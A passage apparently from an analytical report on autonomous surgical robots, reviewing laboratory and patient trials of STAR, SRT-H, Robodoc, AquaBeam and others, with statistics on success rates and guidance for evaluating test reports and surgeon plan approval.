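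The team puts fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue. The software tracks the markers until the bowel comes to rest between breaths, then scans the surface and computes where each stitch should go. It discards any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue. The operator chooses between evenly spaced stitches and a plan with extra stitches in the corners, which are hard to seal. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulls the thread tight and scans again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, the software notifies the operator, who starts a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator shifts the tool slightly and the robot repeats the stitch.

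An earlier version, which Shademan and colleagues described in 2016, sewed the bowel of live pigs in open surgery. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, a review, reports that it beat surgeons on a range of tasks under carefully controlled conditions. The researchers had fixed the bowel in place outside the body, and the operator monitored every part of every stitch. Saeidi and colleagues report that the robot placed 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment.

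In the 2022 study, Saeidi and colleagues tested the keyhole version on phantoms and then on four live pigs. Four surgeons sewed the same kind of phantom, both with ordinary keyhole instruments and with a da Vinci. The phantoms moved 3 mm with each simulated breath, and the researchers pulled each one out of shape three times during the sewing. They counted an extra attempt whenever the operator had to correct a stitch or a surgeon put a needle in and pulled it straight out again.

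| | STAR, phantom | da Vinci, phantom | By hand, phantom | STAR, live pig | By hand, live pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins sewn | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stitches | 118 | 139 | 111 | 86 | 21 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Average time in minutes | 55 | 32 | 51 | 62 | 26 |

On phantoms, STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly on the first try and spaced them more evenly than the surgeons did. It was much slower than the surgeons were when they used the da Vinci, largely because planning and supervision took about 20 minutes per join.

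The new robot's figure fell to 66% in live pigs. Saeidi and colleagues compare the old robot's 57.8% with the new one's 83%, but 66% is much closer to the old figure. They list what went wrong: the pigs differed in size, so the incisions weren't always in the best place; gas leaked from the abdomen; swollen tissue didn't fit between the tool's jaws; and the tool bent where it passed through the body wall. A bench test would be unlikely to produce any of these problems by accident, except the bending.

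The robot also had less autonomy in the pigs than in the phantoms. For safety, the operator fine-tuned its starting position and approved each firing of the needle, and the team reduced the number of plans and replanning steps. Even with this closer supervision, the robot needed more corrections in the pigs than in the phantoms.

One component, the software that detects when the bowel has stopped moving, was almost as accurate on images from live pigs (90%) as on phantoms (91.5%). The accuracy of a simpler image-processing method fell from 76% on phantoms to 58% on the pig images. The better detector was trained on recordings of live pigs, which included the reflections and obstructions that cause errors in a system built on the bench.

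The most important result is how well the joins held. After a week the researchers removed them and raised the pressure inside until they failed or reached 1.2 psi, a limit set to preserve the tissue. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached that limit, but STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons in making leak-free joins. That seems generous when half of its joins failed at less than a fifth of the pressure the surgeon's withstood. But the test included only one join by a surgeon, so it is unclear how often a surgeon's joins would fail. The tissue had healed equally well in all five animals.

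### SRT-H: two learned policies

STAR makes its plan before the needle moves, so an operator can inspect it. SRT-H, which runs on a da Vinci, has no such plan because two learned policies determine its actions during the operation.

Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images and produces an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder or place the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two to use. The low-level policy uses the chosen instruction and images from the endoscope and the cameras on the instruments' wrists to generate about two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, gives these timings.

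Kim and colleagues trained the policies on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as the one that follows a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. The robot learned from these examples how to correct itself.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight new gallbladders, but not always at the first try. In published recordings, it misses the gallbladder with the grasper, overshoots the target with a clip and, more worryingly, aims a clip at both tubes at once. Each time, the high-level policy issued a correction and the robot recovered. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, that policy was right about the next task 97% of the time, about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and about which correction to make 70% of the time. A wrong correction matters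 little while the robot is lining up a grasp, because another follows three seconds later, but once the scissors have closed, a new correction comes too late.

People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments, which is normally a nurse's job, and the robot paused for them automatically. People helped the robot more by choosing this task. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) divides a robotic gallbladder removal into eleven steps, and clipping and cutting are steps seven to nine. By then the surgeon has exposed the area, opened the tissue covering the duct and artery, and isolated both, so the robot only had to tell the duct from the artery.

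In a preliminary comparison, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly. The researchers had altered the instruments so that they made the usual movements without clipping or cutting, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same specimens. This is a good way to match the anatomy, but it can't compare the quality of the clips. Nagy and Haidegger also caution that distance travelled and smoothness, which help distinguish skilled surgeons from beginners, may not measure quality in a machine.

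The researchers also made the task harder by adding red dye to imitate blood, which the robot had never seen in training, and it still did well. The dye changed how the tissue looked but didn't reproduce the continuous bleeding of a cut artery. DOTmed reports that the robot also coped with changed starting positions and followed spoken corrections.

Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, compares STAR, the older robot, to a car on a carefully mapped route. He told Healthcare in Europe that SRT-H is like a robot that can navigate "any road, in any condition". Testing it on eight organs on a bench doesn't support "any condition". But the contrast between the designs is fair, since STAR needs marked tissue within its reach and SRT-H needs neither markers nor a special camera. The drawback of SRT-H's design is that nobody can check the whole plan beforehand.

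### Tumour removal and live animals

A partial nephrectomy removes a kidney tumour with a thin margin of healthy tissue and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. If the surgeon cuts into the tumour, cancer may stay behind, and often nobody knows until the pathologist reports hours or days later. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, on which Krieger also worked, therefore avoids SRT-H's approach of making small errors and recovering from them. A learned network estimates where the tumour lies beneath the surface, conventional software plans the next cut, and a supervisor approves it before the cutting arm moves. The robot observes the kidney again after each cut.

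The robot removed eight tumours from hydrogel kidneys in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them. A version that looked only once, at the start, failed all four times. It punctured three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth attempt because the tools had come too close together. Success therefore depends on the robot continuing to look as it operates, so it shouldn't carry on from memory if it loses the camera view partway through.

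A urologist removed four tumours from the same kinds of phantom, also without cutting into any. The surgeon took just under four minutes on average, compared with the robot's twelve, and removed less than half as much kidney tissue. The robot's closest cut was on average 2.2 mm from the tumour, compared with 0.6 mm for the surgeon's. The robot stayed further away partly because the researchers had set it a 6 mm margin, while they let the surgeon decide.

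The robot and its supervisor achieved the eight clean results together. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, usually because the computed anatomy didn't match what was visible. If each request replaced one plan, the supervisor turned down about one plan in five. Someone also had to reattach the suction gripper by hand three times and switch on the cutting current. The phantoms didn't bleed, and the software can't yet handle bleeding.

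*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy that removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. The policy also controlled the electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut and seal tissue. Its developers believe no learned policy had done this in a living animal before. The policy was in control for 15 to 34 seconds per animal, so people presumably did most of each operation. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy had touched the tissue. The developers attribute this to the controller, not the policy. Engineers need that distinction to fix the fault, but for a committee the result is still three out of four, because a patient would be treated by the whole robot.

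The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. These separate tasks do not make up a complete operation.

The boldest claim comes from Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, whose Toumai robot operated on a 30 kg pig in December 2025. According to News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, the robot carried out a biliary operation, including clamping and cutting the bile duct, without human intervention. Firstpost reports that it completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and then corrected the rest. If so, about one step in eight went wrong at first. It matters which steps those were, but a missed grasp and a misplaced clip would count equally towards the 12%. It is also unclear which duct the robot cut, and cutting the wrong one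 during a gallbladder removal can be disastrous.

No peer-reviewed paper on the operation seems to have appeared. Until one does, a committee should treat the report as a company's account of operating on one pig. The committee should also check whether the robot had any autonomy in a reported "robot surgery" on a live animal. For example, people teleoperated the humanoid robots in the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

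### How many successes are enough

Eight successes in eight independent trials show, with 95% confidence, only that a robot's true success rate is at least about 69%. A robot with a success rate of p has a p⁸ chance of succeeding in all eight, and that chance is 5% when p is 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.69. A robot that fails 30% of the time would still have a perfect score in about one of every 17 sets of eight trials.

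Counting tasks instead of gallbladders doesn't raise the lower bound on the success rate for the whole procedure. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders, and those 136 successes give a lower bound of about 97.8% per task. The robot has to get all 17 tasks right, though, and 0.978 to the power 17 is about 69%, the same as the bound from counting gallbladders. Tasks on the same gallbladder also aren't independent, because a badly placed first clip makes the second harder to place.

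The kidney robot's eight successes are weaker evidence than they appear, for a similar reason. The researchers made two phantoms of each of four patients' kidneys, and they acknowledge that each pair doesn't count as two independent results. With four independent successes, the lower bound on the success rate drops to 47%. For the three successes in four rabbits, it is about 25%.

Serious injuries are much rarer than failed attempts, so showing that their rate is low enough takes many more cases. If n cases pass without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.3% therefore takes about 1,000 consecutive cases without an injury (3 ÷ 0.003). If one injury occurs, the total needed rises to about 1,600 cases, and if two occur, to about 2,100.

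A bile duct injury rate of 0.3% is about the right standard for gallbladder surgery. *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023) puts these injuries in the United States at thousands a year, and Kim and colleagues put gallbladder removals at about 700,000, so 2,000 injuries would be a rate of 0.29% and 3,500 would be 0.5%. Eight operations without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to 31%, about a hundred times the standard.

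The 1,000-case test is also hard to pass. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.3% would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 cases without an injury. Even a robot with a tenth of that rate would fail about one time in four. Showing that a robot is safer than surgeons takes far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%, a trial would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group.

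Tests before the first patient can show that a robot usually works, but not that its worst error is acceptably rare, because nobody will operate on 1,000 pigs to find out. Testers can, however, concentrate on the situations in which that error is likely. For gallbladder surgery, that means including specimens in which the main bile duct is easy to mistake for the cystic duct.

Suppose one patient in 20 has confusing anatomy. If the robot operates on 60 specimens with such anatomy in a row without clipping the wrong duct, its error rate on them is probably below 5%. These patients would then add at most 5% of 5%, or 0.25 percentage points, to the overall injury rate. A laboratory could realistically test 60 difficult specimens. The calculation covers only the hazards somebody thought to include, and it holds only if the specimens are as difficult as real patients, but a committee would learn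 more from it than from another 60 easy successes.

### What a test report should contain

The test report should list every attempt, including abandoned ones, and show the step at which each failure happened. An overall success rate can hide important details. For example, SRT-H's near miss with both tubes was correctly recorded as a success, but it is the event a surgeon would most want to know about. The report should also include failures that the robot corrected by itself and state what would have happened without the correction.

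The report should describe human interventions in the same detail, including whether a person loaded a clip, moved the needle by 4 mm, rejected a plan or took over. It should also state who intervened, what prompted them, and whether the robot had detected the problem. An intervention that depended on an engineer who built the system may not be available in an ordinary operating room.

A committee should ask how the researchers chose their specimens and which ones they rejected. Nagy and Haidegger point out that an expert surgeon can have a higher death rate than a beginner because the expert takes on sicker patients. Similarly, a robot can look good because it was tested on easier specimens. The report should give separate results for specimens with difficult anatomy, such as a short duct, heavy scarring or an extra artery.

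Testers can deliberately disturb the procedure to see how the robot behaves outside the planned conditions. They might shift the tissue, smear the lens, start a bleed, disconnect a camera or give the robot the wrong scan. For each disturbance, the report should record whether the robot carried on correctly, carried on wrongly or stopped. Stopping is often a good result, provided it leaves the patient in a state from which the surgeon can continue.

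Finally, surgeons should do the same task on comparable specimens, with the same goal and their usual instruments. The comparison should include several surgeons, because a single surgeon may be unusually good or bad. STAR's phantom trial met most of these conditions, but its live-animal trial had one surgical control and the kidney study had one surgeon. The comparison should also give more weight to what patients care about, such as leaks, bleeding and damage to healthy tissue, than to speed and smoothness.

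These results apply only to one version of the robot. If the manufacturer retrains a learned policy, the new version may fail where the old one didn't, so the report has to identify the tested software and hardware. It should also state who did the testing. Krieger is an author of the STAR, SRT-H and kidney studies, so they come from one laboratory, and a replication by people with no stake in the robot would be stronger evidence than another success from the same laboratory.

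## Results in patients from robots that already cut by themselves

Robots were cutting patients' tissue without a surgeon's hand on the tool long before STAR first stitched tissue in a pig. Robodoc, a robot that mills bone, entered orthopaedic surgery in 1992, and other machines now remove prostate tissue, harvest hair and reshape the cornea. They are simpler than the laboratory robots because they mostly follow a plan and make few decisions during the procedure. But surgeons have used them on thousands of patients, some of whom researchers have followed for more than ten years. Unlike bench tests, the results in these patients show whether people end up better off.

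### How Robodoc and the TSolution One mill bone

Robodoc's maker became Think Surgical in 2014 and renamed the robot the TSolution One. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons at Singapore General Hospital use it to replace a knee.

The surgeon starts with a CT scan, which the planning software turns into a three-dimensional model of the bones. The surgeon picks an implant from a library and positions a virtual copy of it on the model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. The software then works out the cutting movements. The surgeon therefore makes more of the plan than Lee and colleagues suggest when they describe the software as designing the procedure. A committee should ask which decisions the software proposes and which the surgeon enters.

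In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee, puts a pin through each bone and connects the pins to the robot with a rigid frame. Registration then converts the scan's coordinates into those of the robot's arm. The surgeon touches a series of points on the bone with a probe whose position the robot can measure. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the touched points p₁, p₂, … as close as possible to the scanned surface S, commonly by minimising the sum of squared distances, Σ d(Rpᵢ + t, S)².

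A good fit doesn't prove that the match is right. If the surgeon touches points only on one rounded part of the bone, the software can turn the model a little without making the fit much worse, so the points have to be well spread out. Small angles matter because a cut tilted by 1° at the knee moves the ankle about 7 mm sideways on a 40 cm shin.

The surgeon also puts two small markers in the bone. The markers let the team recover the registration if the bone moves during milling, according to the FDA's summary of the device in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019).

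Once the surgeon starts the robot, it mills the femur and the tibia by itself while water cools the bone and washes away debris. The surgeon keeps hold of an override button, and the stop button on the control pendant latches mechanically when pressed. The robot can't distinguish bone from ligament, as Liow and colleagues point out, so the surgeon has to keep soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the cutter in time. An employee of Think Surgical also has to be in the room to control the robot and correct technical errors, so safety doesn't depend on the surgeon alone.

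### The German hip trial of 2003

Surgeons first used Robodoc in hip replacements, where it hollows out the top of the femur to take the implant's stem. They expected that a better fit would give patients a better hip. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*. They randomly assigned 154 patients to the robot or to conventional surgery with the same implant, and followed the patients for two years.

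| | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Switched to manual surgery after the system failed | 13 | Not applicable |
| Average duration | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Dislocated hips | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or a bad limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

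The robot cut more accurately than the surgeons did. The difference in length between a patient's legs averaged about 2 mm in the robot group and almost 1 cm in the surgeon group, and the robot group's implant stems sat straighter. But 18% of patients in the robot group dislocated their new hip, compared with 4% in the surgeon group.

In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle at the side of the hip that keeps the pelvis level when a person walks. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip*, a review of randomised trials, reports that the surgeons reached the joint from the front and side. That route runs beside the gluteus medius, and a rigid cutter needs a clear path into the bone. Making room for the robot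 may therefore have caused the damage, although the trial wasn't designed to test this.

A success test based only on the bone would have missed these injuries, because they were to the tissue around the cut. The milling could have been accurate in every patient who later dislocated. Early scores for pain and function would also have misled a hospital. The robot patients scored better on one scale at six and twelve months and on another at twelve months, but by two years there was no difference on any of the three scales.

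The comparison also leaves out the 13 patients whose surgeons had to finish by hand. A hospital can't know beforehand which operations the robot will fail to complete, so it needs the results for all 74. Even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the rate would be 11 in 74, or 15%, still about four times the rate after manual surgery. Former patients also went to court over Robodoc.

Results were better in other hip studies. The review *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that in another trial of Robodoc, five patients suffered a broken femur while the surgeon was shaping the bone with a hand rasp, a significant difference in the robot's favour. It also reports that Bargar and colleagues found no significant difference in repeat surgery with Robodoc. In Bargar's 1998 American trial, surgeons reached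 the hip from behind, which largely spares the gluteus medius. The German dislocations may therefore reflect the combination of robot, surgical approach and team, which is a good reason to specify the approach in the delegation.

An average over several robots and techniques can look reassuring even when one combination did serious harm. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* pooled five trials with 541 patients and found no significant difference in repeat surgery between robotic and manual hip replacements. Of the 13 repeat operations in its robotic group, five were for dislocation and three for a severe limp. Those eight match the eight in Honl and colleagues' trial, so they probably come from that trial.

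More recent hip robots may do better. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* cites a comparison of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of robot patients returned to hospital with a dislocation, compared with 0.39% of the others. But the comparison was not randomized, and the surgeon guides the cutter with most hip robots now on sale. *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* reports a vote in which 93% of surgeons agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations, although robots may place the parts more precisely. One reason it gives is that nobody has defined the safest position for each patient, so a robot can place the parts exactly as planned and still not help if the plan is wrong.

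### Knee replacement: straighter cuts, similar knees

The FDA cleared the TSolution One for knees in 2019 after a trial at six American hospitals. Eight surgeons operated on 115 patients, none of whom had a severely deformed knee or an earlier open operation on it. The trial had no control group, so Think Surgical compared the results with published figures for manual surgery.

After three months, 15 of the 115 knees (13%) were more than 3° away from the planned alignment. The company reported a 59% reduction by comparing this with a published figure of 32% for manual surgery, but that figure counts departures from a straight leg, not from each patient's plan. In 40 of the 115 knees, the surgeons planned to restore the patient's own alignment, which need not be straight. The robot followed its plans fairly well, but the trial can't show how much better it was than the same surgeons would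 have been by hand.

To assess safety, the company looked for seven types of serious complication, such as fractures, dislocations and injuries to nerves or blood vessels. None occurred, although the published rates add up to 7.6%. At that rate, at least one case would almost certainly have appeared among the 115 patients. The result is therefore encouraging for the seven complications together, as long as the patients behind the published rates were comparable. It is much weaker evidence about any one complication, because one with a true rate of 1% would fail to appear in about three out of ten trials of this size.

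The trial had one failure that could not have happened in manual surgery, which doesn't use recovery markers. A surgical team left two of the markers inside a patient, who needed no further surgery.

The largest randomised trial is *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship* (2020), by Kim, Yoon and Park in Seoul. One surgeon operated on 1,406 patients between 2002 and 2008, using Robodoc for half of them. After an average of 13 years, knee condition scores averaged 93 in the robot group and 92 in the other. In each group 2% of the implants had worked loose, and the researchers estimated that 98% would last 15 years without loosening or replacement. Complications were equally common. The researchers concluded that they could not recommend widespread use of the robot, given the extra time and expense.

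That is strong evidence against a large benefit. With 674 patients followed in each group, the trial could have detected a difference of about one point in the knee score, which is too small for any patient to notice. The result still calls for some caution because every eligible patient agreed to take part, which is unusual, and the researchers later corrected several errors in the paper. The trial also tested only one surgeon, who did almost 2,000 knee replacements in six years. A robot has little room to improve on someone with that much practice, and might help a less experienced surgeon more.

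In Singapore, none of the knees cut by the robot was more than 3° out of alignment, compared with 19.4% of those cut by hand. In Seoul the two groups did not differ on that measure, as Kim, Yoon and Park confirmed in their *Erratum* (2021). How much a robot improves accuracy depends partly on how accurate the surgeons already are, so a hospital should measure its own surgeons' results before relying on a comparison made elsewhere.

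Three smaller studies also followed Robodoc knees for ten years or more. *Computer and robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty* lists them by their lead authors (Cho, Jeon and Yang), with the share of implants that lasted.

| Study | Length of follow-up | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yoon and Park | 15 years | 98% | 98% |
| Cho | 13.5 years | 98.8% of 160 knees | 98.5% of 230 knees |
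| Jeon | 10 years | 98.8% of 84 knees | 97.5% of 79 knees |
| Yang | 10 years | 97.1% of 71 knees | 92.3% of 42 knees |

The review gives 100% for both of Kim's groups, so the table uses the trial's own figure. Only Yang found a benefit, but the groups were so small that the percentages probably represent two failed implants in one group and three in the other. Jeon's comparison was retrospective, and its title gives the result: *Robot-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty Does Not Improve Long-Term Clinical and Radiologic Outcomes*. None of the four studies suggests that a knee milled by a robot wears out sooner. *Survivorship in robotic total knee arthroplasty compared with conventional total knee arthroplasty* (Chen, Loke and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is still unclear whether robots that cut alone give longer-lasting knees than robots that only guide the surgeon's hand.

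### When the robot can't finish

Surgeons abandoned the robot in 18% of hips in Honl and colleagues' study and in 10% of knees in Singapore. Liow and colleagues cite a rate of 22% elsewhere. The most common problem with the TSolution One is that it registers the knee as outside the cutter's reach. Its plan also can't change much during the operation, so surgeons may have to abandon the robot over a problem they would work around if they were using a saw.

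Switching to manual surgery has its own risks. Surgeons in Singapore abandoned the robot during one operation and then placed the tibial part of the implant too far to one side. The patient needed another operation 20 months later. Liow and colleagues put early repeat surgery of this kind at up to 3.2%. Their percentages fit a group of about 31 patients, in which 3.2% is one person, so the rate is very uncertain. Still, the risk is plausible because the surgeon who takes over has to work around pins, a frame and perhaps a half-cut bone, with less time than at the start.

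Liow and colleagues also report that 6.5% of the robot patients, about two people, had blood clots in a calf vein, and suggest that the rigid leg holder may have contributed. They now stress padding the holder. As with the torn tendon in the hip trial, the likely cause was how the team prepared the patient for the robot.

### Removing prostate tissue with a waterjet

An enlarged prostate can squeeze the urethra and make it hard to urinate. The standard operation is transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), in which the surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves the tissue away with an electrically heated wire. AquaBeam cuts with a jet of salt water instead.

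*Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* describes how the surgeon puts the waterjet probe into the urethra, anchors its arm and places an ultrasound probe in the rectum. The surgeon both draws and approves the plan, which is an outline on the ultrasound image. The robot then turns the jet and moves it along the urethra. The surgeon watches on ultrasound and can stop the jet with a foot pedal.

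The double-blind WATER trial compared AquaBeam with TURP in 181 men with small or medium-sized prostates. The figures below come from three reviews: *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care*, *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* and *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction*.

| | AquaBeam | TURP |
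|---|---|---|
| Men treated | 116 | 65 |
| Time spent removing tissue | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Whole operation | 33 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Men with a complication under the main safety measure | 26% | 42% |
| Men no longer able to ejaculate | 10% | 36% |
| Improvement in symptom score after two years | 14.7 points | 14.9 points |
| Improvement in symptom score after five years | 15.1 points | 13.2 points |
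| Further treatment within five years | 6% | 12.3% |

The robot removed tissue almost seven times as fast but shortened the whole operation by only three minutes, because people still had to set it up, draw the plan and control the bleeding. That saving would not let a hospital fit in more operations.

The most convincing advantage is in sexual function. Lasting minor complications, mainly problems with ejaculation, erection and continence, affected 7% of the men after AquaBeam and 25% after TURP. They accounted for the overall difference in complications, as more serious ones were about equally common. The surgeon can draw the outline to spare the tissue where the ejaculatory ducts open, so the benefit may come as much from the plan as from the robot's precision in following it.

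The differences in further treatment between AquaBeam and TURP patients are so small that they could easily be due to chance. At an earlier count, which one review dates to two years and another to three, five AquaBeam patients (4.3%) and one TURP patient (1.5%) had needed another treatment. By five years the TURP patients had the higher rate, with eight men needing another treatment compared with seven in the AquaBeam group. The later count may include men who only went back to taking medicine.

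### Bleeding after the waterjet

AquaBeam cuts tissue with cold water, which doesn't seal the blood vessels as the hot wire used in TURP does. This made it harder for the surgeon to control bleeding after the robot had finished cutting. It made little difference in the WATER trial, where only one of the 116 men treated with AquaBeam needed a transfusion.

Bleeding was a bigger problem in larger prostates. WATER II tested the robot in 101 men with prostates of 80 to 150 cc at 16 hospitals in the United States and Canada. AquaBeam's maker sponsored the trial, according to *Aquablation therapy in large prostates (80–150 cc) for lower urinary tract symptoms*. *Pharmacological and interventional treatment of benign prostatic obstruction* reports that ten of the men needed a transfusion and five returned to the operating room to stop the bleeding. The robot, the plan and the jet were the same as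 before, but the risk of a transfusion was about ten times as high in the larger prostates. This is a clear reason to include organ size in the operating envelope.

*First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure* reports results from ordinary practice. Five of 182 men needed a transfusion within a week, and surgeons took 14 back to the operating room for bleeding. One man suffered a perforated rectum and needed a temporary colostomy. If that injury happens about once in 182 operations, a trial with 116 treated men, like WATER, would have no cases about half the time.

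Surgeons later reduced the bleeding by changing what they did after the robot had cut. At first they often pressed on the wound with an inflated balloon. They then began to seal bleeding points at the neck of the bladder with an electric current. *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia* reports a transfusion rate of 0.8% in a study of more than 2,000 patients treated this way. So the robot's safety record improved mainly because surgeons got better at the step that follows the cutting. A hospital that used the robot without the newer way of controlling bleeding couldn't expect the same results.

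AquaBeam's successor, Hydros, which the FDA cleared in 2024, adds AI software that helps draw the plan. The jet cuts in much the same way, but the robot now helps generate the options, which the surgeon used to do alone. The WATER results come from outlines drawn by surgeons, so they don't show whether outlines suggested by the software are as good. A committee considering Hydros should ask the company how often surgeons change the suggested outline, and whether the men whose surgeons accepted it did as well.

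### Hair, eyes and other targets

With ARTAS, the hair-harvesting robot, the doctor decides which area of the scalp to harvest and how many follicles to take. The robot then finds each follicle with its cameras, lines up the tool with the angle of the hair and cuts the follicle free. Lee and colleagues note that the robot also adjusts when the patient moves. The operator can pause it between follicles, when no cut is in progress.

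Near-complete automation is easy to accept in hair transplants because the cuts are shallow and repetitive. A transplant can require well over a thousand nearly identical cuts, and people tire and grow careless doing such work. A bad cut usually wastes only one follicle, and the doctor sees it straight away. The robot should be judged by the share of follicles it cuts through by mistake, compared with the share for the clinic's own staff.

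In laser eye surgery, the surgeon enters the correction the patient needs and fixes the eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a thin flap in the cornea and another reshapes the tissue beneath it. The surgeon can stop either laser with a pedal. Nobody seriously proposes doing the reshaping by hand, because a hand can't remove such thin layers of tissue evenly. The plan comes from measurements of the eye, the cutting is brief, and a vision test soon shows whether the surgery worked.

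Gumbs and colleagues use these examples to argue that medicine has already accepted autonomous machines without calling them that. They add radiosurgery, in which a robot delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain, and pacemakers, which they place at the highest level of autonomy "in all but name". A pacemaker acts for years without a doctor watching, but it gives small electrical pulses that a doctor can reprogram, so its record is weak evidence about a machine that removes tissue. Acceptance also doesn't show that patients benefit. Surgeons in Germany had accepted Robodoc before the 2003 trial, and Honl and colleagues describe robotic hip replacement as a common method in Europe at the time.

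Most catheter robots have less autonomy than even the dental robots, which drill along a path the clinician has set. CorPath GRX, which guides catheters into the arteries of the heart, has a set of automatic movements, but the doctor steers with a joystick. No patient trial seems to have been published yet for robots with learned policies such as SRT-H's. Companies may announce a first patient before such a trial is published. An announcement can show that an operation is possible, but a committee would also need to know how many patients the company treated, how many operations the surgeons had to finish themselves, and how the patients were months later.

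### What these robots have in common

All of these robots need accurate information about the tissue's position until the cut is finished, and each has a reliable way to get it. The TSolution One cuts rigid bone held in a rigid frame, and the laser cuts an eye that is fixed in place. Soft tissue such as the prostate and scalp can also be cut this way. AquaBeam cuts the prostate using ultrasound taken with the probe already anchored, and ARTAS repeatedly locates the next follicle on the scalp.

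With all of these robots except ARTAS, a person can inspect the whole plan before the cutting starts, although this protects the patient only if the person checks it well. ARTAS chooses many of its cuts during the operation, which is tolerable because each mistake does so little harm. Liow and colleagues want future versions of the bone robot to allow changes during the operation too, since its inflexibility is one reason surgeons abandon it. A robot that could change its plan might finish more operations, but the surgeon's approval at the start would then cover less of what it did.

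Each robot also does only one kind of cutting. Surgeons expose the joint, hold the ligaments aside and stop the bleeding. Much of the harm in these trials arose from these surrounding steps rather than from the robot's cutting. The torn tendon was linked to the access to the hip, and the transfusions came after the waterjet was used. Both robots would have passed a test of the milling or the jet alone. A committee should look for a trial that compares complete operations with and without the robot, and follows patients long enough to detect a dislocation or a leak.

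All of these robots are simple to stop, usually with a button or a pedal, but the risk of stopping depends on what remains to be done. A doctor can stop ARTAS after any follicle and continue by hand or on another day. A surgeon who stops the robot partway through a hip operation has to finish at once with other instruments, as happened with 13 of Honl and colleagues' 74 patients.

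## Checking and approving the robot's plan

Software can already plan some treatments as well as doctors do. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), three doctors reviewed a software plan and a manual plan for each of 20 patients. They would have approved the software's plan in 58 of 60 reviews and the manual plan in 55, and they rated the software's plan better in 45. If a surgical robot planned this well, its surgeon might reasonably question whether its plans still need anyone's approval.

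The surgeon's approval of the plan is the main safeguard on today's more autonomous robots. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, describe surgeons adjusting the plans of CyberKnife, a radiosurgery robot, before it treats the patient. Lee and colleagues note that for cleared robots at autonomy levels 2 and 3, the surgeon controls risk by deciding what the robot should carry out. They doubt that this will be enough for robots with more autonomy.

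A surgeon who approves a knee plan can choose the alignment and allow for ligament tension, which a scan doesn't show. The surgeon can also catch a gross error, such as a plan for the wrong leg. Studying the plan also prepares the surgeon to supervise, because they learn where the cutter should be.

Approval becomes a formality when the surgeon has no practical way to test the plan, no time to do so, or no alternative if the plan is bad. A surgeon can also approve a plan whose problems only appear during the operation. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 95 hip replacements by one surgeon, who accepted every AI plan without editing it. The surgeon then fitted a different size of cup than planned in 38% of hips and a different size of stem in 36%. About one cup in six was at least two sizes away from the plan. The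 surgeon was operating by hand and could adjust to the bone and soft tissue, which would have been harder if a robot had already milled the bone to the approved size.

### What the surgeon needs to see

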